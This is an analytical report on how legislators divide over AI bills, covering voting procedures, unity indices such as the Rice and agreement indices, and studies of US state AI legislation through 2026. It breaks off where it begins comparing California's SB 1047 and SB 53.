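# How AI legislation divides lawmakers, and what that predicts for AI safety bills

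## How to read a recorded vote on an AI bill

Artificial intelligence (AI) legislation governs how companies build AI systems, how businesses and governments use them, and what information the systems may draw on. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. South Korea's National Assembly passed a general AI law at the end of that year, and Japan's Diet passed one in 2025. In the United States, state legislatures have passed most AI laws, while Congress has argued about whether to let states regulate AI.

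Most of the evidence about how lawmakers divide over these laws comes from roll-call votes, in which a chamber records each legislator's choice by name. Politicians in all these places already disagree about how far government should regulate business, so the simplest guess is that AI bills will divide them the same way, with the left wanting more rules and the right fewer. That guess may be wrong, because a socialist and a nationalist may both distrust a very large technology company, and a member whose district hosts data centres may put local jobs ahead of party doctrine. Roll calls can help test the guess, but the tallies are easy to misread.

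### The kinds of bill

A frontier safety bill puts duties on developers of the most capable AI models to prevent severe harm, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. Only a handful of companies train such models, so few bear the direct cost, but those companies can afford lobbyists.

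Consumer protection and discrimination bills affect much more of the economy than frontier safety bills do. Colorado's 2024 AI law, which dealt with biased automated decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, placed duties on the employers and lenders who use the software as well as the companies that develop it. A local chamber of commerce has much more reason to fight a bill like that than a frontier safety bill.

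Promotion bills offer AI companies and researchers money, computing power or official encouragement. Japan's 2025 law mostly promotes AI and carries no fines, while South Korea's combines promotion with duties on companies. A large majority for a promotion bill is weak evidence that the same members would support restrictions.

The comparison includes laws on personal data, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016, and on online platforms, such as its Digital Services Act of 2022, because they raise the same disputes about large firms and state surveillance as the current wave of AI bills, and lawmakers have been voting on them for longer.

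A single law can be several of these things at once. HowTheyVote.eu, a site that publishes European Parliament votes, has an *Artificial Intelligence Act* page whose summary lists safeguards on general-purpose AI, limits on biometric identification by police, a ban on social scoring and a right for consumers to complain. A member who disliked the police provisions and a member who disliked the burden on developers each had one vote on the whole package. Lee (2025), in *Collective contributions to polarized voting*, built this problem into a statistical model of the US Senate. Each senator in the model has several separate leanings, and each vote involves some of them, which may reinforce or oppose one another. Three dimensions, one of them a shared tendency towards consensus, were enough to reproduce the main patterns of agreement and division, but a single left–right dimension was not.

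### Voting rules and party discipline

American state chambers vote by roll call, by standing or a show of hands, or by voice, and each chamber's rules determine what goes on record, according to a Wyoming Legislature paper on electronic voting. The rules are strict in New York, where the constitution, as published by the State Senate, requires a majority of all members elected to each house to pass a bill, forbids amendments at the last reading, and requires the ayes and nays to be entered in the journal. The Assembly's rules, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, let a member abstain only because of a conflict of interest.

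California's rules are looser, and its records are harder to read. Members there can decline to vote. This has the same effect as a "no", and the public record doesn't distinguish it from an absence, according to CalMatters' *California lawmakers keep dodging tough bills by not voting*, a nonprofit newsroom's analysis of votes in 2025. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, missed 299 votes that year and attributed more than 200 of them to excused absences, many of which fell during discussions with policy leaders about AI. A reader of the record could mistake those absences for quiet opposition to the bills.

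California Democrats rarely defy their party openly. Former lawmakers told CalMatters that voting "no" risks retaliation from the bill's author and anger from wealthy lobbying groups. When Jasmeet Bains cast the only Democratic vote against a 2023 bill on oil company profits, party leaders and the governor's office rebuked her at once. Republicans can also withhold their vote instead of voting "no". Tom Lackey, one of nine who did not vote on a slavery-reparations bill, called this a "soft 'no'".

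Congress decides many questions by voice vote or unanimous consent, and only a roll call records how each member voted. Party leaders control committee seats and the floor schedule, but members win their nominations in primaries at home, so a senator with secure local support can break with the party and stay in office. *Explaining Differences in Voting Patterns Across Voting Domains Using Hierarchical Bayesian Models* (2023), a study of the House of Representatives from 1973 to 2014, summarizes earlier findings that party membership shapes procedural votes, while votes on final passage are also affected by elections, district spending and conflicting pressure from constituents and party leaders. A procedural vote on an AI bill is therefore a poor guide to what members think of AI.

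Under *Rule 194* (European Parliament, 2025), members vote by show of hands by default. Only votes for and against count, unless the EU treaties require a special majority, so a member can abstain without blocking a text. Final votes on legislation have been roll calls since 2009. The European Parliament (2014) later wrote the same requirement into its rules for final votes on reports, but kept roll calls on amendments only on request. Members sit in political groups, which are alliances of national parties. Under the "Independent mandate" rule (European Parliament, 2025), no group can order a member how to vote. However, national parties choose who stands for re-election, and a member whose national party and political group disagree has to decide how to vote.

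South Korea records individual votes more consistently than Japan, but parties in both countries have punished members for breaking ranks. Japan's upper house votes by push-button and publishes each member's choice. The lower house usually votes by standing, which leaves little record beyond party positions, although one-fifth of the members present can demand a vote by name. Japanese parties normally bind their members, and in 2005 the governing Liberal Democrats refused to renominate those who had voted against privatising the post office. South Korea's National Assembly routinely records votes electronically, and members are required by statute to put conscience before party. Yet in 2020 the governing Democratic Party formally warned Keum Tae-sup for abstaining on one of its priority bills. Because the Assembly also passes many bills almost unanimously, a single abstention there can be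 more informative than several "no" votes in an American legislature.

### The left–right baseline and its three rivals

The left–right division is the usual disagreement over how far government should regulate business, and any new division has to explain a vote better than it does. Support for a bill that adds duties for companies should be highest on the left and fall steadily towards the right, and the reverse should hold for a bill that removes duties. *Cohesion and Coalition Formation in the European Parliament*, a study of which political groups vote together, found that cooperation between groups matched their left-to-right seating order almost exactly. This leaves little room for another explanation unless support for a bill clearly departs from that order.

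Whether a party holds power can also affect its votes in ways that look like ideology. The majority sets the agenda and votes for it, and Lee shows that the majority party in the Senate votes "yea" more often than the minority, whichever party holds the chamber. In Japan, where the cabinet drafts most successful bills, an opposition party may vote "no" more because it opposes the government than because of any view of AI.

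Under a **populist alignment**, the anti-establishment left and right vote together against large technology firms or against the centre parties. In the European Parliament, The Left and nationalist groups would vote against the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and liberals. In Congress, progressive Democrats and populist Republicans would vote against the mainstream of both parties. There is some precedent for this. *Cohesion and Coalition Formation in the European Parliament* found that right-wing Eurosceptic groups mostly voted with other conservatives but sometimes joined the far left. A vote does not show this alignment if the two ends vote on opposite sides, or if both reject a bill but one wanted stronger rules and the other wanted none.

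An **industrial alignment** would divide lawmakers by their region's or country's stake in the AI industry and in economic competition, and so split parties internally. Californians of both parties might resist a federal rule that Midwesterners of both parties accept, or French members from rival groups might vote together to protect a French developer. If members of the same party vote alike regardless of their local industry, this explanation is wrong. In the European Parliament, party groups can also produce national differences. If most Italian members abstain, it may only be because one large Italian party sits in a group that abstained. The industrial explanation becomes persuasive when Italians from several groups break with their groups in the same direction.

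A **civil-liberties alignment** would divide lawmakers over surveillance, privacy and state power, whatever their views on business regulation. Greens, some liberals and libertarian conservatives would vote together against a security-minded centre. This coalition should appear in votes on issues such as face recognition or the scanning of private messages, but not in votes on issues such as product safety. If it is equally visible in both, something other than civil liberties explains it. If votes on surveillance bills follow the usual left-right order, there is no such alignment.

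### Measuring division

Party difference is the share of one party voting yes minus the share of the other party voting yes. If 90% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a bill, the difference is 60 percentage points. Whether a difference is large depends on the chamber. The CalMatters analysis of California in 2025 found that Democrats voted "aye" 95% of the time. The average Republican voted "no" 22% of the time and missed nearly 400 of about 2,200 votes, or roughly 18%, which leaves about 60% for "aye". The typical party difference in Sacramento is therefore around 35 points, so an AI bill with a gap of that size is about as divisive as an ordinary bill there.

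The same figures depend heavily on how missed votes are treated. When only votes cast are counted, Democrats were above 99% and Republicans were at about 73%, which shrinks the everyday difference to about 26 points. Both ways of counting are valid, but comparing a figure from one with a figure from the other means little.

Party difference also has a blind spot. It is zero when 95% of each party votes yes, and it is zero when each party splits down the middle. To tell these cases apart one needs a measure of unity within a party. The oldest in common use is the Rice index, in which Y is the number of yes votes and N the number of no votes:

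Rice index = |Y − N| / (Y + N)

It runs from 0, for an even split, to 1, when everyone who votes yes or no is on the same side. Abstentions do not enter into it. That is tolerable in New York, where members can hardly ever abstain, and a serious defect in the European Parliament, where they do so freely. Hix, Noury and Roland (2018), in *Is there a selection bias in roll call votes?*, use a modified version that treats abstention (A) as a third choice. This is the agreement index:

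Agreement index = (max(Y, N, A) − ½ × (total − max(Y, N, A))) / total

One subtracts half the number of members who chose something else from the number who made the most popular choice, then divides by the total number voting, Y + N + A. The result is 1 if all members make the same choice and 0 if they divide equally among the three choices.

The votes of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR), a right-wing political group, show why the choice of index matters. In March 2024, 38 of its members voted for the AI Act, 8 voted against and 13 abstained. In June 2026, 13 voted for the AI omnibus that amended the Act, none voted against and 62 abstained, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* page.

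The Rice index is (38 − 8) / (38 + 8) = 30/46, or 0.65, for 2024 and 13/13, or 1.0, for 2026. Taken alone, these figures would suggest that the ECR had united behind the law. The agreement index is (38 − 10.5) / 59, or 0.47, for 2024 and (62 − 6.5) / 75, or 0.74, for 2026.

| ECR vote | Yes | No | Abstain | Rice index | Agreement index | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 38 | 8 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.47 | Yes |
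| June 2026 | 13 | 0 | 62 | 1.0 | 0.74 | Abstain |

The group did become more united, because five in six of its voting members abstained. An agreement score is therefore of little use unless the reader also knows which choice was most common in the group. Scores on the two indices also can't be compared directly, because a party that splits evenly between yes and no, with no abstentions, scores 0 on the Rice index and 0.25 on the agreement index.

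The left–right baseline should produce a large difference between the parties and high unity within each. An industrial alignment should produce a small difference and low unity in both parties. A populist alignment could produce the same numbers in a two-party chamber, so readers can tell the two apart only by checking which lawmakers broke with their party. The populist account fits better if those lawmakers come from the ideological edges of their parties, and the industrial account fits better if they come from districts with the same industries.

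### What floor votes leave out

Bills that reach a floor vote are an unusual sample, because most bills that fail are stopped earlier. CalMatters (2024) traced 2,403 bills that died in California's previous two-year session and found that only 25, about 1%, failed because a majority voted "no". Another 1,045 died in the "suspense file", where the appropriations committees set aside bills that cost money or are politically troublesome. Committee chairs never gave a hearing to 668 more, and authors withdrew 364. Some speakers have also required authors to prove they had the votes before a bill came up. Political scientists call leaders' power to keep a bill from coming to a vote "negative agenda control".

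Such filtering probably biases the tests against finding an industrial alignment, because leaders have the most reason to bury bills that would split their own party, and those are the bills on which such an alignment would show. A party's members can therefore vote together on a series of bills while disagreeing a good deal in private. The amount of filtering varies by state. Colorado voters approved a measure in 1988 that requires a public hearing for every bill, although the political scientist Peverill Squire told CalMatters that there are still many ways to prevent a thorough debate.

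Trends also depend on which measures come to a vote. In Lee's Senate data, strongly bipartisan "yea" votes fell from 41% of roll calls in 1981–83 to 27% in 2021–23. In the model, most of the growth in polarised voting comes from the shrinking number of votes that attract both parties. What the Senate votes on has changed, and a count of party-line votes on AI would also partly measure which bills come to a vote.

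Researchers disagree about how much selection matters in the European Parliament. Carrubba, Gabel and colleagues (2006), in *Off the Record*, pointed out that many legislatures decide only a minority of questions by roll call and that these may not be a random sample. Their data for 1999–2000 supported this. Non-legislative resolutions made up over three-quarters of roll calls but less than half of all votes, and the Greens requested roll calls unusually often. Hix, Noury and Roland tested the effect of selection using a 2009 rule change that made roll calls compulsory on final votes. If groups had been requesting roll calls when they expected to look united, unity on final votes should have dropped after the change, relative to unity on amendments. Instead, average agreement rose slightly on both, from 0.782 to 0.793 on final votes and from 0.760 to 0.788 on amendments, and the difference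 between the two increases was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is reassuring only about comparisons of group unity. Hix and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot observe how members behave when their votes are not recorded. They also cite a Swiss study by Simon Hug, which had electronic records of the unpublished votes and found that parties were more united when the vote was public.

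A final "yes" can also hide disagreement over a law's contents. By the time the European Parliament takes its last vote, negotiators have often settled the text with the member governments, and a member who lost every amendment may still prefer the deal to nothing. Bressanelli and colleagues, who studied EU legislation from 1999 to 2011, found that early deals of this kind raise unity only in the centrist groups. The populist test can therefore mislead, because the procedure tends to produce a united centre and scattered dissent on both edges whatever the subject. Both of the ECR votes above were on negotiated deals. Roll calls on amendments are better evidence, but they exist only where someone asked for them.

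Lawmakers can also cast the same vote for opposite reasons. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, in *Ends Against the Middle* (2023), give the example of a survey question on whether current immigration enforcement is about right. Conservatives disagree because they want more of it and liberals because they want less. Standard methods for placing legislators on an ideological line assume that people who answer alike think alike, so they misplace anyone who votes "no" because a bill does too little. Even a small number of such votes can cause large errors. Anthony Fowler and Jeffrey Lewis examined House votes from 1889 to 2022 and found that only 1% to 3% were protest votes, meaning votes by majority-party members against bills they would otherwise support. The University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* reports that without a correction for these votes,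 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and other members of the left-wing "Squad" ranked between the 56th and 187th most liberal members, while with the correction they were six of the seven most liberal.

Summary maps of ideology can fail to show a small faction. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Euclidean Ideal Point Estimation From Roll-Call Data via Distance-Based Bipartite Network Models*, simulated a chamber with two parties, each containing 70 mainstream members and a faction of 10. Half of the 400 bills divided the parties and half divided the factions. Two standard methods still showed only two party clusters and did not separate the factions from them. A handful of AI bills among thousands of others would affect such a map even less, so finding a new alignment requires checking how each member voted on each AI bill. The most informative vote for detecting a populist alignment is a shared "yes".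 If the far left and the far right both support the same amendment to tighten rules on large developers, they at least agree on what the law should require.

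## What surveys, case studies and statistics show about US state legislators

State legislatures are a good place to start testing whether AI divides lawmakers in a new way, because both Democratic and Republican states have passed AI laws. Political scientists have two main sources of evidence on these legislatures. One combines a survey of legislators with case studies of five bills, and the other is a statistical analysis of recorded votes. Both stop in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November made AI a national political issue, and two years before California's legislature passed SB 1047. They cover disputes over hiring software, insurance pricing and face recognition from a time when few voters were paying attention.

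### Four triggers of party conflict

Many early AI bills passed with votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff argue that this happened because AI was new. Legislators had no party line to follow, so a lot depended on how a sponsor presented each bill. Four features of a bill could still trigger a party response.

The problem definition is what the sponsor says is wrong. Legislators face a fairly new problem if the complaint is that nobody can see how a program reaches its decisions, but they already know what their party thinks if the complaint is that the program discriminates by race.

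A bill's policy tool is what it would require people to do, from telling job applicants about the software to getting a regulator's approval for it. Stronger tools bring lawmakers back to the old argument about the size of government.

Stakeholders are the people and groups who testify and lobby. A hearing where insurers oppose civil rights groups resembles many earlier fights, unlike a hearing dominated by computer scientists.

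The policy area matters because each area has its own committees, lobbyists and history of party conflict. Political scientists call this combination a "subsystem". A sponsor can present a bill on bail software as a matter of criminal justice, where the parties are far apart, or of government use of technology, where they are closer.

Jacobson and colleagues say a sponsor is "subsystem shopping" when they change a bill's stated problem, policy tool or witnesses to find the policy area where it has the best chance. This differs from "venue shopping", in which advocates choose an institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. AI suits subsystem shopping because it affects so many fields that few AI bills clearly belong to one policy area.

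The theory is compatible with the left–right baseline because it predicts that an AI bill will divide legislators along left–right lines once something in the bill reminds them of the usual argument.

### What legislators said in 2021 and 2022

In December 2021 Jacobson and colleagues emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could reach, allowing staff to answer on a member's behalf. They received replies from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of just under 2%. No office in California or Texas replied. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

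Of the legislators surveyed, 65% said it was better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 96% said AI needed careful management. A law requiring companies to carry out risk assessments for certain AI products had 45% support, second only to a privacy law. The parties did not differ significantly on when to start regulating or on whether to require risk assessments.

The parties disagreed more about what government should do. Among Democrats, 67% favored formal regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Another 53% of Republicans wanted government to monitor companies and offer incentives without formal rules, and 8% wanted companies to regulate themselves. Since about two-thirds of respondents in both parties wanted to "start regulating AI now", many Republicans must have meant something weaker than a binding law. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than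 Democrats to support building government expertise in AI.

| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Would support a data privacy law | 70% | 61% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: predictive policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: automating jobs | 30% | 18% |
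| Risks outweigh benefits: personalised recommendations | 53% | 48% |
| Risks outweigh benefits: self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

The widest gaps in the table concern weapons and policing. Most Republicans in this sample were comfortable with police and military uses of AI. That fits poorly with the civil-liberties alignment, in which libertarian conservatives are expected to join the left against state power.

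The respondents also disagreed about whom to listen to, with Republicans ranking private companies one standard deviation higher than Democrats did. On ethical and social questions, however, legislators of both parties ranked academics second on average out of seven groups, which gives a bill's sponsor some reason to invite them to a hearing.

Jacobson and colleagues then looked for underlying dimensions in the answers of 91 respondents who had completed all 12 main opinion questions. The largest dimension, which accounted for 53.9% of the variation, set innovation against ethics and regulation and was only weakly related to party. A second dimension, which accounted for 21%, did relate to party. Several questions cover the same trade-off in different words, which would produce a strong first dimension almost automatically. The first dimension's weak link to party is more interesting, because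 it suggests that opinions had not yet divided along party lines.

The sample is too small to show whether the parties differ on risk assessments. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a party gap would need to be about 18 points to be statistically significant on the usual test, so a gap large enough to defeat a bill could go undetected. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is too big to be a sampling accident, but the 2% who answered an email about AI in 2021 were probably more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The questionnaire also gave examples of AI such as spam filters, warehouse robots and skin cancer diagnosis, so respondents who supported risk assessments were probably not thinking about a model that might help someone build a weapon.

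### Five bills in three states

Jacobson and colleagues counted 19 measures specifically about AI that state legislatures enacted between 2019 and 2022. Most set up study groups or encouraged the industry, and only six imposed rules. The researchers followed five of the six through hearings and floor debates, leaving out an Alabama law on face recognition for lack of records.

The earliest case was Idaho's HB 118 in 2019. The bill, sponsored by the Republican Greg Chaney, originally required proof that pretrial risk assessment software was free of bias. This software estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime, and judges can use the score when they set bail. In committee, Representative Hartgen denied that bias based on characteristics such as nationality existed. Mark Manweiler, who spoke for the state's criminal defence lawyers, called algorithmic bias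 a theoretical problem and said the existing bail system's unfairness to people without money was a real one.

Chaney and the bill's other supporters changed their argument, now saying that the main problem was that nobody could see how the software weighed each factor. The bill narrowly passed committee, and Chaney then agreed to amend it. The new version dropped the requirement to prove that the tools were free of bias, but kept public access to their documentation, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature, which had a Republican supermajority, passed it unanimously.

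The bill had help from an unusual pair of lobbyists, Jeff Clayton, who ran the American Bail Coalition, and a representative of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The coalition is a trade group for bail insurers, whose business shrinks if software leads judges to release people without bail. Clayton was central to drafting and amending the bill. The ACLU representative told the committee about a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions. This interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it broadened the subject from criminal justice to government software in general.

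Illinois passed HB 2557 the same year, requiring companies that used AI to analyse video interviews to tell job candidates and get their consent. The House labour committee approved it without debate, and two of the three witnesses who registered their support represented the Chamber of Commerce. On the floor, the Republican C.D. Davidsmeyer called it "a good, you know, personal protection bill".

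Two years later, HB 53 required more of employers. Those that relied only on AI to decide whom to interview in person would have to report the race and ethnicity of applicants, interviewees and hires to the state. The bill included no penalties, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". A small bloc of Republicans in each chamber still voted no, and opponents objected to the burden on small businesses.

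Colorado's SB 169, also from 2021, covered insurers that use algorithms and outside data to set prices. It required them to test their own systems for discrimination and report the results. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the bill or asked for radical changes, and 12 civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

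In 2022 Colorado's SB 113 paused new purchases of face recognition by police and public schools and set interim rules while a working group wrote permanent ones. Although it was a strong measure, some of the most vocal Republican opponents of the insurance bill voted for it. Six academics testified, all in favour. The only opposing witnesses came from the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a company that sells face recognition to police. The state's police chiefs supported a pause, so the companies lacked their customers' united support.

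These histories fit the theory, but they cannot show which trigger mattered most, because several triggers occurred together. Colorado's insurance bill combined an argument about race with organised business opposition, duties on private firms and a policy area in which the parties already disagreed. The face recognition bill differed from it in nearly every respect. The two Illinois bills come closest to a controlled comparison, since the state and the subject were the same, but the later bill introduced both race and a reporting duty.

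The left–right baseline explains much of the pattern more simply. The party-line vote was on rules for private business, while the two bills that restricted public agencies drew support from both parties. The Illinois bills regulated private employers, and they began to lose Republican support when the duties became heavier. The baseline does not explain Idaho, where the same bill went from a narrow committee vote to unanimous support after its sponsor dropped one argument and the duty that went with it.

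Jacobson and colleagues studied only enacted bills, which also limits the comparison. A Democratic majority can enact a law without Republican help, so its party-line votes show up in the sample. In Idaho, a bill that most Republicans opposed would have died and been left out of the sample.

They also warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Democrats supported notice and consent as a first step towards stronger regulation. Some Republicans may have supported it because it implied state approval of the technology and might prevent tougher rules. Representative Flowers, an Illinois Democrat, worried about that in 2019. Such a coalition lasts only until someone proposes stronger regulation, as HB 53 showed.

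### Thirty-two roll calls

Recorded votes can show whether the pattern holds beyond a few well-documented bills. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) starts with 181 AI bills that state legislatures considered between 2018 and 2022. Of these, 27 (15%) became law. The researchers found 32 roll calls from 2019 to 2022, mainly on final passage. They report a total of "over 1,700 votes", but their regressions use 3,003, of which 1,710 were on consumer-protection bills.

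Two people read each bill and sorted it into one of two groups. They classed a bill as consumer protection if it had language about protecting the public from misuse of AI, preventing discrimination or promoting equal opportunity. All other bills went into the second group, and most of these dealt with economic development. Utah's SB 96, for example, created a research partnership between universities and companies.

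Parinandi and colleagues then used regression, which estimates how the chance of a yes vote changes with one characteristic while holding the others fixed. The figures below come from the models that allow for differences between states. A coefficient of −0.158 means the chance of a yes vote was 15.8 percentage points lower.

| Characteristic | Consumer-protection bills | Other bills |
|---|---|---|
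| Republican instead of Democrat | −0.158 | +0.018 (not significant) |
| One unit more conservative | −0.085 | −0.017 (not significant) |
| Sits on the relevant committee | +0.044 (10% level only) | +0.032 (not significant) |

On consumer protection bills, the predicted chance of voting yes was 99.8% for a Democrat and 84% for a comparable Republican. So most Republicans voted for these bills, which is unsurprising because the bills had reached a final vote.

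The 16-point gap is the estimated difference between a Democrat and a Republican of the same ideology. The gap between actual legislators is usually larger, because Republicans are usually more conservative than Democrats. On the ideology scale, which runs from roughly −3 to 3, the expected gap between a Democrat and a Republican two units to the right would be 0.158 + (2 × 0.085) = 0.328, or about 33 points. The result held when the researchers accounted for votes on the same bill not being independent of each other.

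Party had no detectable effect on support for the other bills, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a Republican shortfall of more than about 4 points. Economic development bills did not attract extra support from conservatives, although one might have expected them to.

The expected left–right split appears on consumer-protection bills but not on the other group. Its size is uncertain, because all but one of the 18 consumer-protection bills that Parinandi and colleagues list came from states where Democrats controlled the legislature. Republicans in California or Illinois may have voted no as much to oppose the majority as because of their views on AI. That cannot be the whole explanation, since 11 of the 15 entries in the other group also came from Democratic states and show no comparable gap. But the data contain almost no cases of Democrats voting on a Republican majority's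 consumer-protection bill.

Some of the 18 bills are also only loosely connected to consumer protection. Illinois HB 645 set up a task force on the future of work. Washington's SB 5092 and SB 5693 were state operating budgets that included AI provisions, so the votes on them probably exaggerate the division over AI. The article lists the Idaho law as a ban on algorithmic bias, but the legislature removed that part before passing it.

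### Did AI votes become more partisan?

Parinandi and colleagues also compared AI roll calls with other state roll calls. Early AI votes divided the parties less than the average vote did, but by 2022 the average AI vote divided them more. In their regression, the party score for other votes rose by 0.007 a year, and the score for AI votes rose by 0.079 a year more than that. This difference is about twice its standard error, just enough for significance at the 5% level.

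They call the score "party unity", but their description of it matches party difference. A formula that does what they describe would be:

Party difference = |(D_yes − D_no) − (R_yes − R_no)| / 2

Here D_yes is the share of Democrats voting yes, and the other terms follow the same pattern. If every Democrat votes yes and every Republican votes no, the result is 1. The article's footnote prints something else:

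Printed formula = ||D_yes − D_no| − |R_yes − R_no|| / 2

This version gives the same party-line vote a score of 0, because both parties are equally united. If the researchers used the version they printed, the rising score would mean that one party was becoming more divided than the other. Judging from the text, the printed version appears to be a misprint, but anyone relying on the trend should recalculate it.

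Even if the trend is real, legislators may not have changed their minds. In the article's list, consumer-protection bills were seven of the 14 entries for 2019 and six of the seven for 2022. Those are the bills that divide the parties, so the average would have risen even if every legislator had kept the same views. Lee found a similar effect in the US Senate, where a changing mix of votes produced much of the apparent polarisation. The Illinois bills are better evidence of a real change because the same legislature returned to the same subject, although the second bill required more than the first.

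### Which states pass AI laws

The amount of argument over AI laws in a state need not match the number it adopts, so Parinandi and colleagues separately analyzed which states enacted AI laws and when. Adoption was more likely where Democrats held the governorship and both chambers. In the model that counts repeated adoptions, the coefficient was 1.79, meaning the odds were about six times as high.

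That finding is significant only at the 10% level. If party control made no difference, a result at least this strong would occur by chance up to one time in ten, and the conventional limit is one in twenty. The plausible range runs from no effect to a nearly fortyfold increase in the odds. The article's supplement, which measures how far each bill advanced, also finds a positive effect that is significant only at the 10% level. Party control had practically no effect in a model of which states introduced AI bills, and the average ideology of a legislature did not predict adoption.

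The economic results passed stricter tests but are less solid than they appear. States adopted fewer AI laws when unemployment and inflation were high, and the researchers suggest that legislators feared looking careless about jobs. But the inflation figure is national, so it cannot explain differences between states in the same year. Unemployment peaked in 2020, when the pandemic cut many legislative sessions short, which may also have reduced the number of AI laws.

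Two Brookings studies extend the state comparison to 2025 using a different method, qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that tend to occur with an outcome. The method can show that different combinations lead to the same outcome, but it doesn't estimate how much each condition contributes. Neither study looks at individual votes.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 bills. Democratic-leaning states with younger populations introduced many of them, and so did richer states with Democratic governors. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington fit both descriptions. Republican-leaning states introduced few, as did poorer states with older populations. The researchers conclude that some states lack the money and staff to legislate on AI, and others lack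 the desire to.

Pass rates for state AI bills have varied by subject. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, followed 386 bills up to 20 October 2025. Bills on responsible governance passed most often, at 44 of 114 (38.6%). Only 15.5% of transparency bills had passed, and the share was lower still for bills to protect individuals. In an earlier count from Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*, six of 13 employment bills had become law, but only two of 12 health bills.

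The states where bills did not pass included rich, Democratic-leaning ones. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology companies there persuade legislators to delay legislation. That would fit an industrial alignment, but the study has no data on lobbying or on how members voted. Legislative calendars may also explain the result. The "not passed" group includes bills that were still pending, and California, New York and New Jersey have two-year sessions, so a bill that stalls in 2025 can stay alive into the next year.

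The party pattern in bills almost disappears in signed laws. The Consumer Federation of America (2025), an advocacy group, found that states Donald Trump won in 2024 enacted 136 of the 219 AI bills signed in 2025, or 62%. Trump won 31 of the 50 states, also 62%, so these states passed AI laws almost exactly in proportion to their number. California ranked first for active bills but 12th for laws signed.

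Many of those laws would be uncontroversial in any state, though. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, written for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, Hayden (2026) analysed 276 AI-related laws enacted from 2023 to 2025. Forty-three were budget or spending laws. Only 33, or 12%, placed specific duties on AI developers or deployers, and they came from just 12 states, a few of them Republican. The number of AI laws a state passes is therefore a poor measure of its willingness to regulate AI companies.

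### What changed after 2022

Parinandi told the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025) podcast that the 2019–2022 study was "already dated". Since then, Parinandi said, legislators in both parties had competed for AI investment, and Democrats had become more hesitant to regulate. Parinandi's example was Josh Shapiro, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, who wants to make the state a hub for data centres. This looks more like an industrial alignment than anything in the earlier votes did, although one governor's position is weak evidence of how legislators divide.

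Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* reports that Republicans generally favoured minimal regulation and economic growth, while Democrats favoured early regulation with ethical safeguards. It draws on bills from 43 states in 2023 and 2024.

By 2026 the two parties were at least working on more of the same subjects. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July. About 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted at least one, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. Two Democratic states passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, in 2025, and six Democratic and eight Republican states did so in 2026. Broad rules against algorithmic discrimination, which had divided legislators most reliably, nearly disappeared from the agenda, and Colorado cut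 back its 2024 law on the subject.

David Primo, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, told Michigan Public (2026) that big tech has "scrambled the typical ideological alignments of the left and the right". Sponsorship counts don't fully support this. The share of enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties was 32% in 2025 and 31% in 2026, so bipartisan sponsorship did not become more common. Two states can pass similar chatbot laws without any legislator in either state crossing party lines. Sponsors also disagreed over the contents, with Republican-backed bills more likely to require strict age checks and parental oversight. Because the counts don't include individual votes, they can't show whether a populist alignment exists.

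Legislators also differ by party on which level of government should regulate AI. In a March 2026 poll of the Ohio legislature, reported in Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026), 73% of Democrats wanted the federal government to regulate AI and 7% wanted the states to. Among Republicans, 28% preferred federal regulation, 40% preferred state regulation and 8% wanted none. Only 40 members answered, and the percentages fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so 73% of Democrats would be 11 people. Still, 40% is a striking share of Republicans to favor state regulation while a Republican president was trying to restrict state AI laws.

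Republican states have passed chatbot laws but no frontier safety bills. By July 2026, according to Brennen, only California, New York and Illinois had passed laws or bills requiring developers to adopt safety frameworks, and Democrats controlled all three legislatures.

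## State floor votes on frontier safety bills

California's legislature has voted on two frontier safety bills by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. SB 53 kept the transparency rules and dropped most of the heavier duties. Many of the same members voted on both bills, so their votes are a rough test of whether Republicans object to any regulation of frontier developers or only to the stricter kind. In the Assembly, SB 53 gained the votes of a few Republicans and many more Democrats who had not voted for SB 1047.

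### What the two California bills required

SB 1047 covered companies that spent at least $100 million training a model or $10 million modifying one, CalMatters reported. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) and *SB 53* (2025) pages set out the duties in each bill's final text.

| Duty | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
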